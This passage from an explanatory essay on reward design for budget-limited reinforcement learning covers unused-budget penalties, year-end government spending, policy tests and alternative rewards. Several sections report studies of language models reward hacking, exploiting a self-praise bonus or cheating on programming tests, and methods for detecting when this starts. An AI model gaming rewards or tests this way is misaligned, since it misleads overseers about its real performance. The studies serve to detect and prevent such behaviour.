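With no charge, the trader refuses every offer, because the score doesn't penalize keeping the lot. Any charge between $1 and $5 gives the best result. A $10 charge doubles the share of lots sold at the last chance, but the extra sales are all at the $5 discount, when waiting until morning would have cost $3. In this example, having no charge loses much more money than setting it too high, which is a fair argument for a penalty when leftovers have a real cost.

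Designers can avoid choosing a penalty size by making the program trade any remainder at the market price when the deadline arrives. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses this rule and describes it as realistic because traders often set a time limit. Wang uses the same rule for the main comparisons, so no policy can look cheap by failing to finish. Over 1,000 test episodes, a small neural network's orders cost less than the benchmark policy's by 0.133 per cent of order value, or $1,330 on a $1 million order. This saving came from better decisions during the order, so it does not measure the effect of the charge at the deadline. It disappeared when the markets' fees were constant.

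A large enough penalty has nearly the same effect as a forced sale. *Optimal Position Management for a Market Maker with Stochastic Price Impacts* (2015) proves that raising the penalty can make the final position as small as the designer likes. But a final position of zero is not always desirable, because a market maker (a firm that continually offers to both buy and sell) can usually keep some stock. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a program that must finish with no stock to one that may keep up to half of a set amount. The second avoids the cost of selling in a hurry. However, the comparison values the retained stock at the midpoint between buying and selling prices, which assumes that the firm can keep it at no cost or risk.

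*Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) argues that the market determines how large the charge should be. Let C(q) be the cost of getting rid of q leftover shares. If C(q) is zero and at its minimum when q is zero, then it is about ½C″(0)q² for small q. A penalty of the form kq² should therefore have k = ½C″(0). If selling 1,000 shares at once costs $50 and the cost grows with the square of the number sold, selling 2,000 costs $200, and the penalties should also be $50 and $200. A penalty ten times larger will teach the program to pay far too much to finish on time.

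### Money that expires at the end of the year

Public agencies often face the opposite situation, in which leaving money unspent would help the government but the agency would lose it. Many receive an annual budget and must give up whatever remains when the year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for nearly 9 per cent of the annual total, compared with about 2 per cent if agencies spent evenly.

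The year-end surge in spending can happen without waste, because an agency that keeps money back for emergencies will have some left in the final week and may still have decent uses for it. Information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings than others, which is stronger evidence of waste.

*Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) cites a 2007 survey of staff who spend the US Defense Department's budget, in which 95 per cent saw a problem with the efficiency of year-end spending. On average, those interviewed judged 32 per cent of this spending to be low-priority or partly wasted. The paper also repeats the story of a military officer ordered to buy a railway wagon full of toilet paper before the year ended.

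Siemroth cites research on British government agencies which found that procrastination was a cause as well as expiry. He also cites work showing that a planner who tries to get the most value from a budget without knowing future needs will spend cautiously early on and often finish with money unused. Pressure to minimise the leftover lowers the value of what the planner buys.

Letting agencies carry unused funds into the next year seems to help. Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from doing this, and Siemroth summarises their finding as a smaller surge in spending at the end of the year.

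### Why an official spends everything

Siemroth's model explains the waste without assuming that officials are careless. In the model, a principal (such as a government) gives an agent (such as a department head) a budget b in each of two years. Each year's spending need is equally likely to be any amount from zero to some maximum, and only the agent can observe it.

The principal and the agent each gain 1 for every dollar spent on a real need. Beyond that need, the principal gains nothing from spending, but the agent still gains α per dollar, where α is between 0 and 1. The extra dollars might buy a more luxurious office chair or a trip to a conference at a beach resort. If unspent money expires and nobody checks, the agent meets the real needs first and then spends the rest, because it gains nothing from money that expires.

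Carry-over gives the agent a reason to save. Suppose the agent can keep a share s of each unspent dollar. If the agent saves x, next year's budget is b + sx, and another saved dollar is useful only if next year's need exceeds that amount. The agent therefore saves until

α = s × (probability that next year's need exceeds b + sx)

Take a budget of $100,000, needs of up to $200,000 and α = 0.2, which matches an example that Siemroth plots. If the first year brings no needs at all, the agent does the following:

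| Share carried over | Saved | Misspent | Next year's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 80% | $62,500 | $37,500 | $150,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

The agent saves slightly more when 80 per cent of savings carry over than when all of them do. When part of each saved dollar goes back to the principal, the agent has to save more to be safe next year. Siemroth shows that partial carry-over can be better than full carry-over if the agent gains little from misspending and the principal's money is expensive. The difference is small in this example, and it matters much less than introducing carry-over at all. The lower share prevents $2,500 of misspending but leaves $10,000 less for next year's needs.

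The principal can also pay for audits and punish misspending. Without carry-over, the best rule is to audit only spending above a threshold, and an agent with few needs spends exactly up to it. If carry-over works, the best rule may be to audit mid-range spending but not the largest amounts, because an agent with few needs would rather save some of the money, so one that spends everything probably needed to. When both audits and money are expensive, it can be best to give the agent less than the most it could need.

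Governments rarely set their rules this way. Since 2010, British agencies have been able to carry over all their unused money up to a cap of 0.75 per cent of the budget for large agencies and 4 per cent for small ones. Washington State's 1997 scheme let agencies keep half their savings. The state chose that share because promising the other half to education made the reform politically possible.

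There is also a case for rigid budgets. Siemroth cites a 2019 model by Khalil and colleagues in which an agent can work to reduce costs, and refusing carry-over sometimes increases effort and output. The agent always spends the whole budget in that model, so the model was not designed to study year-end waste.

### How far the comparison with learned policies goes

In Siemroth's model, α has the same effect as the penalty rate L has on a learned policy, because both make needless spending worthwhile to the decision-maker. The timing of that spending is also similar. In the model, an agent who faces several needs during a year does at least as well by delaying the misspending until the end, when no further needs can arise. In the five-day alert example, the penalised policy also held back its alerts on the first two mild days and then used them up.

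But officials have this incentive even without an added penalty for unspent money. A learned policy under a hard cap gets no personal benefit from spending. If its budget expires and its reward matches the true objective, it spends the last units only where they do some good. The federal spending surge is therefore not evidence that expiring budgets make learned policies wasteful, though it suggests what to expect when a designer rewards spending for its own sake.

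Officials also fear that an agency with money left over will get less next year, and politicians may treat unspent funds as a sign that the agency isn't doing its job. Siemroth mentions both motives but leaves them out of the model. In the model, the principal can't infer next year's needs from this year's spending, so it has no reason to cut the budget.

Most learned policies have no equivalent of this fear, because the budget in one episode does not depend on what the policy used in the last. A similar incentive could arise if an agency set each summer's alert budget to the number issued the summer before and trained a policy on episodes lasting several summers. Leaving alerts unused would then reduce the next summer's budget, and the policy could learn to issue more alerts to prevent this, even without a penalty for unused ones.

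Carry-over also does not automatically work for learned policies. It works on an official who expects to need the money next year, but a policy trained on single summers is not rewarded for anything that happens after the summer ends. A later section considers how to build carry-over into training.

### What does a leftover unit cost?

The advertiser, the trader and the government can all apply the same test by asking what the principal loses when one more unit of budget goes unused. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $1.50. If the next click costs $1.20, leaving a dollar unspent loses 25 cents of net value. If it costs $1.80, leaving the dollar unspent saves about 17 cents. A reward equal to the value of the clicks minus the money paid already includes both results. Adding a penalty for unused budget would count the loss twice and turn the saving into a loss.

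A separate penalty makes sense for a loss that the reward leaves out. For the trader, that loss is the cost of selling the remaining shares the next day, which one can estimate from market data. For a utility that has promised customers at least nine event days a year, it is the loss from breaking the promise, and it applies only to the days below nine. A government can use an unspent dollar elsewhere, so it gains from leaving the dollar unspent unless the agency had a real need for it. For a heat alert still unused after a cool summer, the loss is probably zero, and any penalty would overstate it.

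## How can one tell that a policy spends only to avoid the penalty?

A policy that uses its whole budget may be doing the right thing. In a hot summer, an agency with ten alerts should issue all ten, so a designer can't tell from the total alone whether the penalty affected spending. To find out, the designer can change the need, the budget or the reward and see how spending responds. These tests range from a few minutes of work with pencil and paper to another round of training.

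### Score two invented episodes

Before training, the designer can compare the scores of two episodes in which nothing needs doing, one that spends none of the budget and one that spends all of it. The episode that spends nothing should score higher. In the five-day example with a budget of three alerts, five mild days score −3L under the penalised reward if no alerts are issued and −3 if all three are, so the reward favours needless alerts whenever the penalty rate L is above 1.

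If the penalty applies only when the task fails, the check needs a second pair of episodes that both end in failure. The check detects an incentive to waste interventions, but it cannot show whether a learner will discover that incentive.

### Log the true objective apart from the reward

Training scripts often track only the coded reward. They should also record the true return and the number of units used at regular intervals. In a healthy run, the true return rises with the coded reward, and then both level off. If the coded reward keeps rising while the true return falls, the policy is improving its score at the expense of the designer's goal.

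A shrinking penalty alone does not show that a policy spends only to avoid the penalty. In the five-day example, the penalty shrinks when a learner goes from never alerting to alerting on hot days, and shrinks again when it goes on to use every alert, but only the second change lowers its true return.

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a training environment that logs the two scores separately (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A small language model answers open-ended questions, and a larger one grades the answers. A second grader adds 0.5 points if an answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined score typically kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. After training on health questions with the self-praise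 bonus, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus. The bonus is a fairly close parallel to a subsidy for each intervention, although the experiment has no budget.

The log can reveal waste only as well as it measures the true objective. In the heat-alert simulator, no alert can raise that day's admissions, so the true return would look good even if a policy wasted alerts. The log can also miss waste if the learner never passes through a better stage. For example, a learner that begins by alerting on the first three days, then learns to wait for hot ones, improves from −0.60 to 0.97 on both scores, and neither curve suggests that 2.98 was possible.

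### Plot interventions against need and time left

The designer can then group the policy's decisions by level of need and time remaining, and plot how often it intervened in each group. In the five-day example, a policy that follows the true objective never alerts on a mild day. The best policy under the penalty doesn't alert on mild days during the first two days either, but it alerts 64 per cent of the time when day 3 is mild, 90 per cent when day 4 is mild and 97 per cent when day 5 is mild.

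Late spending on days when an intervention does no good is a sign that a policy spends only to avoid the penalty. More frequent use near the deadline doesn't prove waste, because a good policy also becomes less selective as a saved unit has fewer chances to be useful. Suppose today is merely warm and an alert would gain 0.5 points. With one alert left and one day still to come, keeping it is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, so a good policy waits. On the last day, keeping it is worth nothing, so a good policy uses it to gain the 0.5 points.

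This test requires a measure of need that is independent of the policy. For a language model, one could count the tokens it writes after first reaching its final answer, although some of those may be useful checks. The plot also cannot show what caused the waste, since the standard algorithms in the heat-alert simulator spent their alerts too early even without a penalty.

### Run episodes with no need

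A policy that spends only to avoid the penalty can look sensible in an ordinary season, because some days usually warrant an alert. A designer can test for this by running the policy on a summer with no dangerous days, when it should issue few alerts or none. Over five mild days, the penalised policy issues all three of its alerts, and the unpenalised one issues none.

For a reasoning model, the equivalent test is a trivial question with a large token budget. Unanswerable questions are also useful, because a penalty that applies only when the model fails rewards padding only in those cases. A model that doesn't use tokens just to avoid the penalty stops early on both kinds of question.

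A policy may issue needless alerts in a cool summer because its training included no cool summers, or because it learned to overestimate how much alerts help. Neither cause is related to the penalty, so a bad result here is a reason to run further tests.

### Give the policy a different budget

As the budget grows, a policy that responds to need should stop using more of the budget once it exceeds what is worth doing, while a policy that is avoiding the penalty will keep using more. The table gives the best policies for the five-day example with L = 2, recalculated for each budget.

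| Budget | Alerts, no penalty | True return, no penalty | Alerts, with penalty | True return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.02 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.81 | 2 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5 | −1.00 |

As the budget grows, the policy without the penalty levels off at one alert, the average number of hot days, while the penalised policy always uses its full budget. Both catch the same hot days, so the whole difference in true return comes from needless alerts. At a budget of five, the penalised policy alerts every day and scores 1 point less than an agency that does nothing.

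The test has to include budgets well above any likely need. When the budget rises from one alert to two, both policies use more alerts and both improve, so a designer who tested only those budgets could easily miss the problem.

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, recommends it when nobody can specify the correct output but the tester can specify how the output should change when the input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. Whatever answer the program gives for n, its answer for n + 1 should be n + 1 times as large. For alerts, the tester can replay the same weather with a budget far above the need and then raise the budget by one alert. This should change almost nothing, and the tester can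 check it without knowing the right number of alerts.

*Gimitest* points out that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A policy that never alerts would pass the budget test perfectly.

A trained policy may also react badly to an unfamiliar budget, so the test is most reliable when training included a range of budgets. Even then, the test can show that use follows the budget but not why. In the token-budget experiment by Xia and colleagues, for example, use rose with the budget even before they trained the controller with a penalty.

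### The bridge-maintenance study

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied tests like these to a learned policy for maintaining three bridges. Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses what to do with each bridge. Doing nothing is free, a minor repair costs 1 unit, a major repair costs 2 and a replacement costs 4. The policy gets a budget of 10 units every four years, and unspent money does not carry over. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and the episode ends if any bridge fails.

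For each year the episode continues, the policy earns 1 point minus a twelfth of a point per unit spent. Spending therefore lowers the reward, and unused budget carries no penalty, so the study is a useful test of whether an expiring budget is enough to cause spend-down.

#### How the method gets exact probabilities

Designers usually test a policy by running many episodes and averaging the results, which gives only an estimate and can miss rare events. Gross used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probabilities exactly. The trained policy always picks the same action in the same state, so only chance affects what happens next. The program starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.

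The probability p(s) of an eventual failure from state s is then an average over the states that could follow it:

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of p is 1 if a bridge has already failed and 0 if the 20 years have ended safely. The program solves for p in all other states.

The calculation needs only the states that this policy can reach, here 27,856 instead of 156,579, and it took less than a minute. It can still fail on larger problems. An earlier paper also titled *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool and tested it on a laptop, where it handled a collision-avoidance task with 1.9 million states but failed on one with 3.1 million. The results are also exact only for the model, which may differ from real bridges.

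#### What happened when the policy saw a false date

The tool can change one of the policy's inputs while the environment keeps the true value. Gross first fixed the input for the year of the four-year budget cycle and calculated the probability that the policy would ever empty the budget. A policy that had learned to spend down before renewal should empty the budget more often when this input is set closer to renewal. The probability was about 5 in a million with the input fixed at the third year and about 0.4 in a million with it fixed at the fourth. Gross concludes that the policy had not learned to use up its money before renewal.

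One would expect this from a reward that charges for spending, but the measure is weak because a policy can spend most of its budget without reaching exactly zero. The action that this policy chose in the most states costs 4 units, so taking it in two years leaves 2 units, too few for a third. When the policy chooses an action it cannot afford, the simulator substitutes another. The budget also renews before the fourth year's cost is deducted, so spending in that year reduces the next cycle's budget, and a policy would have to use up leftovers in the third year. Average spending in each year of the cycle would have been a better measure.

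Gross then changed the policy's input so that it always indicated one of the last four of the 20 years. This raised the probability of a bridge failure from 3.5 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The policy had apparently learned to save money near the end by letting the bridges deteriorate. Repairs still lower the score then, but many of the failures they prevent would happen after the episode is over.

The deadline therefore made this policy spend too little. A penalty for unused budget would instead encourage spending, and above a twelfth of a point per unit it would outweigh the charge for spending. The false-date test could detect either problem if the designer checks both spending and outcomes.

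#### Calendar or condition?

Gross also measured how strongly the policy's output reacted to small changes in each input. The year and the position in the budget cycle had more influence than the condition of any bridge. In states where only bridge 3 was in poor condition, that bridge's rating ranked sixth in influence among the seven inputs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a sepsis treatment policy, which achieved the best possible survival probability in its model but relied mainly on previous doses rather than the patient's changing condition.

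Neither policy had an unused-budget penalty, so these patterns have other causes. But such a penalty would probably make the date and the remaining budget more influential, and this check could reveal that.

The bridge study covers one policy from one training run, with invented deterioration rates. The best possible policy in this model has a failure probability of zero, so some of the odd behaviour may result from poor training. Gross also varied the budget, but only from 9 to 11 units, and again reported only the chance of emptying it. That range is too narrow to show whether spending followed need.

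### Compare the policy with a simple rule

One can compare a learned policy with a simple rule, which is very easy to test but must be allowed to leave budget unused. In the five-day example, alerting only on hot days scores 2.98, while the penalised policy scores 0.97. If a learned policy scores lower than such a rule and also spends more, the extra spending may serve only to avoid the penalty.

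A benchmark that uses the same number of interventions would not reveal wasted interventions. Alerting on the first three days regardless of the weather scores −0.60, so the penalised policy would look good by comparison. The heat-alert study's comparison with random days has this limitation, since it measures how well a policy chooses its days, not whether it issues too many alerts.

The designer can also edit the trained policy's decisions. Cancelling every alert on mild days raises the penalised policy's true return from 0.97 to 2.98, because the policy still issues alerts on the same hot days. Gross made a similar edit in the bridge study by changing every replacement to a major repair. The failure probability stayed at 3.55 per cent, so in that model replacement was more expensive than major repair but no safer.

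These comparisons depend on the choice of rule, because a wasteful policy can beat a rule with a badly chosen threshold. Cancelling some interventions can also affect later ones.

### Retrain without the penalty

The other tests can show waste, but only a change to the reward can show that the penalty caused it. The designer retrains the policy with L set to zero and everything else the same, ideally with several random seeds. If use falls and the true return stays the same or rises, the penalty was causing waste. If both fall, at least some of the extra spending was useful. Xia and colleagues found that both fell at their larger token budgets.

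If nothing changes, the budget may be binding or L may be too small to matter. The effect can appear abruptly as L rises, as in the five-day example, so it helps to try several values of L.

The test is hard to interpret if the retrained policy stops acting. That result shows that the penalty prevented inaction, but the original policy may still be wasteful. In this case, it may help to continue training the finished policy with L at zero, which also takes less training than the original test. If the needless interventions disappear and the useful ones remain, the penalty was probably sustaining the waste.

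### Can measures that compare rewards find the fault before training?

Some methods compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called EPIC. It removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains across a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so 0 means the rewards are equivalent and 1 means they are opposites.

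EPIC could miss an unused-budget penalty. It ignores shaping because the term for the final state shrinks to zero over an endless discounted episode. In an undiscounted heat season, that term can be the penalty itself. If the designer codes the penalty as a reward of L times the fall in the remaining budget, EPIC removes it as shaping, and the distance between the rewards with and without the penalty is zero. If the designer codes it as a reward of L for each alert, the distance is above zero, because EPIC also compares rewards on impossible transitions, such as an alert that leaves the budget unchanged. The result therefore depends on a coding choice that doesn't change the best policy.

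Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the correlation between the two rewards' total returns over whole episodes. This measure can be badly misleading in the five-day example. If the hot-day policy issues U alerts, its true return is 3U and its penalised return is 5U − 6, so the two correlate perfectly. The penalised policy uses every alert, so its two returns are identical. Even an equal mix of episodes from both policies gives a correlation of 0.82, because lucky weather raises both returns. Averaging by policy shows that the hot-day policy has the higher true return but the lower penalised one.

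EPIC's results also depend on which transitions the sample includes. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is too high. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on random behaviour and almost zero on expert behaviour, but 0.397 on a mixture. For alerts, the sample would need to include both episodes with unused alerts and episodes with needless ones.

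*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of measures that take the environment into account. A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically, so in theory it detects any penalty that changes the ranking. In tests on random problems, one of these measures correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

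A distance above zero would be weak evidence of this fault, because a penalty too small to change the best policy can still reorder the worse ones and make the distance positive. The theory also assumes discounting, which fits a heat season poorly. Estimates can also be far off. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when the real distance was zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that some STARC measures need calculations that can be about as complex as training a policy, which removes much of the reason to use them.

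#### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

All these measures need the true reward, or a good substitute for it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) avoid that need in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* by asking people which behaviour they prefer. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares those preferences with the coded reward's ranking. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of behaviours on which the two agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

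The five-day example has four policies to rank: alerting on hot days only, the best policy under the penalty, alerting on the first three days, and never alerting. Suppose a health official ranks them by true return. The coefficient is then 0.67 when L is 0.99, 0.33 when L is 1.01, and zero when L is 2. The coefficient would therefore catch this fault, as long as the official sees both wasteful and frugal behaviour. Comparing the two invented episodes is the smallest version of the same test.

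A general check needs much more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which covers rewards for a racing game, found that the coefficient predicted post-training preferences clearly better than chance only once it used about 100 comparisons.

The coefficient seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward for a simulated spacecraft landing. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

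### Detecting or predicting when the problem starts

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a model starts exploiting a flawed reward. Their reference point was the step where two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the combined and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They then gave a language-model agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent compared early and late answers, looked for a feature that had spread, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when the spread began.

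The best version came within 16 steps of the reference in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs in which the model exploited the bonus, so it does not measure false alarms.

Such an agent might detect a rise in alerts on mild days, but nobody has tested one on a budget problem. A designer who already suspects that the penalty is causing these alerts can just count them.

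The experiments also suggest that exploitation starts sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took 460 to 478 steps to exploit it. It took 68 to 116 steps to exploit features that were about equally common in good and poor answers. If this carries over to budgets, a learner could start exploiting a penalty for unused units early in training, because it has to intervene to do anything useful.

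*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of cheating on programming tests before a language model's main training run begins. It defines onset as the first step at which the model cheats in at least half of its sampled answers. The simulator learns from a few runs that need less compute how correct, cheating and other answers become more or less common during training. Using ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11 per cent. Predictions from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 24 per cent.

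This method would not reveal that a penalty causes waste, because it needs a detector that already recognises the bad behaviour. For alerts, the designer would first have to define a wasteful episode and observe some in smaller runs. The method could then help the designer compare training plans. Deng and colleagues used it to find an order of training tasks that nearly doubled the time before cheating took over. If the penalty for unused budget exceeded the harm of a needless intervention, the wasteful policy would still have the highest score, so a similar delay would help only if the designer stopped training in time.

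## How can the penalty be replaced without the policy lapsing into inaction?

The obvious fix is to delete the penalty, and sometimes that is enough. In the five-day alert example, deleting it makes the hot-day policy rank first again, with a true return of 2.98. But if the designer added the penalty because the learner had stopped acting, the learner may stop again. The right replacement therefore depends on why the designer wanted the penalty. None of the available experiments replaces an unused-budget penalty with something else, and most concern agents that use too much, so some of the case for each replacement rests on calculation.

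### Pay for each use and refund what is left

Some designers add the penalty to keep a learner experimenting. They can instead give the policy L points each time it issues an alert, and L points at the end for each alert still unused. This is the corrected shaping term from the second section, with the potential of every final state set to zero. With three alerts and L set to 2, every policy gets 6 extra points.

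| Policy | True return | With the penalty | With payments and refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on hot days only | 2.98 | −1.04 | 8.98 |
| Best policy under the penalty | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
| Never alert | 0 | −6 | 6.00 |
| Alert on the first three days regardless | −0.60 | −0.60 | 5.40 |

The last column ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does, and this holds for any L.

If the learner discounts later rewards, fixed rewards of L no longer work. Over a 152-day summer with γ = 0.99, a refund of 2 at the end is worth only 0.44 on the first day. Issuing an otherwise unused alert on the first day therefore adds 1.56 to the return, which outweighs a harm of 1. The designer has to use the full shaping formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which also gives a small reward for waiting. With γ = 0.9 and three alerts left, the reward is 0.6 for waiting and 2.4 for issuing an alert.

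A safe term may not be useful. A learner that starts with estimates of zero and updates them at each step gets 2 − 1 = 1 point for an alert on a mild day and nothing for waiting, so it issues alerts and learns their effects. Its preference for needless alerts fades as it learns about the refund. In a long season this could take many episodes, and until then the learner would tend to use its alerts early.

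The refunded term does not help methods such as GRPO, which score each episode against its group's average, because every episode receives the same 6 points. Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP* that an extra signal contributes to learning in such a method only if it differs between episodes.

They tested a signal that does differ, a credit for each verified step towards a mathematical proof. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 90 per cent success after an average of 4.4 training iterations with the credit and 7.0 without it. In software repair, they considered a similar credit for each test the program passed, but the model made no partial progress, so there was nothing to reward.

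For heat alerts, the natural equivalent is a credit for alerting on a hot day. A policy that alerts at random will sometimes receive this credit, and mild-day alerts never receive it. Unlike the refunded reward, the credit permanently raises the value of hot-day alerts.

### Charge for the missed hot day

If the concern is missed opportunities, the designer can penalize them directly. Suppose the reward falls by M points for each hot day that passes without an alert while the policy still has alerts left. This penalty can lower other policies' scores but never the hot-day policy's, so the hot-day policy stays best however large M is.

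When M is 2, a policy that never alerts scores −2 instead of 0, so a learner stuck on that policy has more to gain from starting to alert. In the one third of periods with no hot day, the new penalty is zero whatever the policy does, so it gives the policy no reason to use up leftover alerts on ordinary days.

A policy can avoid the missed-day charge, M, by running out of alerts. If a learner cannot yet tell hot days from mild ones, alerting on a random day is worth −0.2 points, while waiting loses 0.4 points on average when M is 2. The learner therefore does slightly better by alerting every day. The unused-budget penalty, L, has the same fault, only much stronger. When L is 2, it makes alerting on a random day look 2 points better than it is, compared with 0.4 for the missed-day charge.

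Penalizing every missed hot day, even when no alerts remain, stops the policy from avoiding the penalty by using up its alerts. But it also raises the value of a hot-day alert from 3 points to 5, so the policy may save too many alerts. Suppose today is warm, one alert is left, and tomorrow, the last day, has a 0.2 chance of being hot. Using the alert today would gain 0.8 points, while keeping it is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so a good policy uses it today. With the penalty, keeping it appears to be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the policy waits.

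Li and Shi's rule to "penalize *commission*, never omission" seems to forbid a penalty for missed hot days. Their reason is that an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps. That reason doesn't apply here, because an agent with alerts left cannot avoid a penalty for a missed hot day by doing nothing. But their other requirement, that a program can check the penalised event reliably, does apply, so the quality of the penalty depends on how well a hot day is defined.

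The hospital system for monitoring mothers after childbirth uses a missed-opportunity charge of this narrow kind, but its designers did not test the system without it. The case for such charges is therefore mostly theoretical.

### Price leftovers at what they are worth

If an unused unit causes a real loss, the penalty should equal that loss, as in the share-trading example. An agency that loses 0.5 points for each alert it doesn't issue can set L at 0.5, and the hot-day policy remains best. Tripling the penalty to be safe would bring the waste back.

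Unused units can also have value if the policy can use them later. One way to build this into training is to make each episode cover several budget periods and let unused units carry over. The policy then learns the value of saving from experience, but it needs more data. Considine and colleagues had 11 summers of weather, which contain only nine overlapping runs of three summers, though a designer could create more by combining summers at random.

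The other way is to keep short episodes and add a final reward for what the remaining units could achieve in the next period. Suppose the agency's three alerts have to cover two five-day periods. At the end of the first period, one remaining alert is worth 2.02 points, two are worth 2.81 and three are worth 2.98. If the last day is warm and an alert would gain 0.5, a policy with three left should issue one, because that lowers the value of the remaining alerts by only 0.17. A policy with one left should wait, because issuing it would give up 2.02 points.

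A single value per unit could not produce both decisions. The right values also depend on the next budget. If the second period brings three new alerts, carrying one over adds almost nothing (0.02 points).

Carry-over can work within a single episode too. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve three maths problems in one response of at most 5,120 tokens. The reward depends only on correct answers and the right format. Tokens saved on the first problem remain available for the other two, so padding an early answer leaves fewer tokens for later ones. Tokens left over at the end don't affect the reward.

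The models still used fewer tokens when they later solved problems one at a time. A model with 4 billion parameters used 16 to 32 per cent fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy rose on all five tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40 to 63 per cent fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose on three tests but fell from 91.4 to 87.6 per cent on MATH-500 and from 40.0 to 33.3 per cent on AIME 2025, where the drop was two questions.

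### Enforce the limit outside the reward

A hard cap prevents overspending without a reward term. The policy takes its remaining budget as an input, and the program removes every action that would exceed it. Doing nothing always uses none of the budget. In a season of fixed length, the policy also needs the remaining time as an input, because having two alerts left calls for different decisions in June and September.

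Mguni and colleagues used this method in MINT, a system that first decides whether to intervene and then how strongly. One of their tests uses a simulated adolescent with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes for 24 hours, the policy can give fast insulin, slow background insulin or nothing, with a budget of 40 interventions. In one variant, they replaced the cap with a penalty of 0.1 for using the budget and no longer showed the policy how much of the budget remained. In another, they kept the cap but removed the separate decision about whether to intervene.

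| Version | Interventions | Time with glucose in range |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with hard cap | 40.0 | 91.0% |
| Charge of 0.1 instead of the cap | 82.6 | 96.7% |
| Cap, but no separate decision to intervene | 43.4 | 61.0% |

(The count treats simultaneous doses of both insulins as two interventions, which is why the last version can exceed 40.)

With a deduction from the reward for each intervention, the policy used 106.5 per cent more than its budget. A deduction discourages interventions but doesn't limit them, so a policy will exceed the budget whenever the benefit seems to outweigh the deduction. The extra doses improved glucose control, and glucose never fell too low in any version, so keeping to the cap made control worse. If the cap of 40 is a true clinical limit, however, the policy that exceeded it can't be used.

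The result comes from one training run per version on one virtual patient. The variant also changed two things at once, and Mguni and colleagues tried only one size of charge. The variant charged for use, so the result isn't direct evidence of what an unused-budget penalty would do.

MINT's other results are more encouraging for a designer worried about inaction. MINT has no penalty for unused budget, yet it used all 40 available interventions in each of its five main runs on the diabetes task, where the budget was binding. In a stock-control task with a budget of 60 orders, it placed about 39 and still met all demand.

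The policy in the last row of the table delayed acting in a way that an unused-budget penalty would not penalise. In one test episode, it did nothing for over six hours while glucose climbed to 255 mg/dL, well above the target limit of 180. It then used its whole budget, leaving no unused budget to penalise. Separating the decision to act from the choice of dose solved the problem without changing the reward.

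MINT's forerunner, LICRA, also gives the policy the number of interventions remaining, but it does not block interventions beyond the budget. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni and colleagues replace the normal reward with −Δ at every step after the policy has exceeded its budget. This works if Δ is large enough, which the designer has to judge. The formula also checks the count before each action and assumes that episodes never end. In a season of fixed length, an extra alert on the final day would escape the penalty because there is no later step.

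### Let the training program set the price

Many methods for constrained problems learn a price for the budget. After each round of training, the program updates a multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(U − B))

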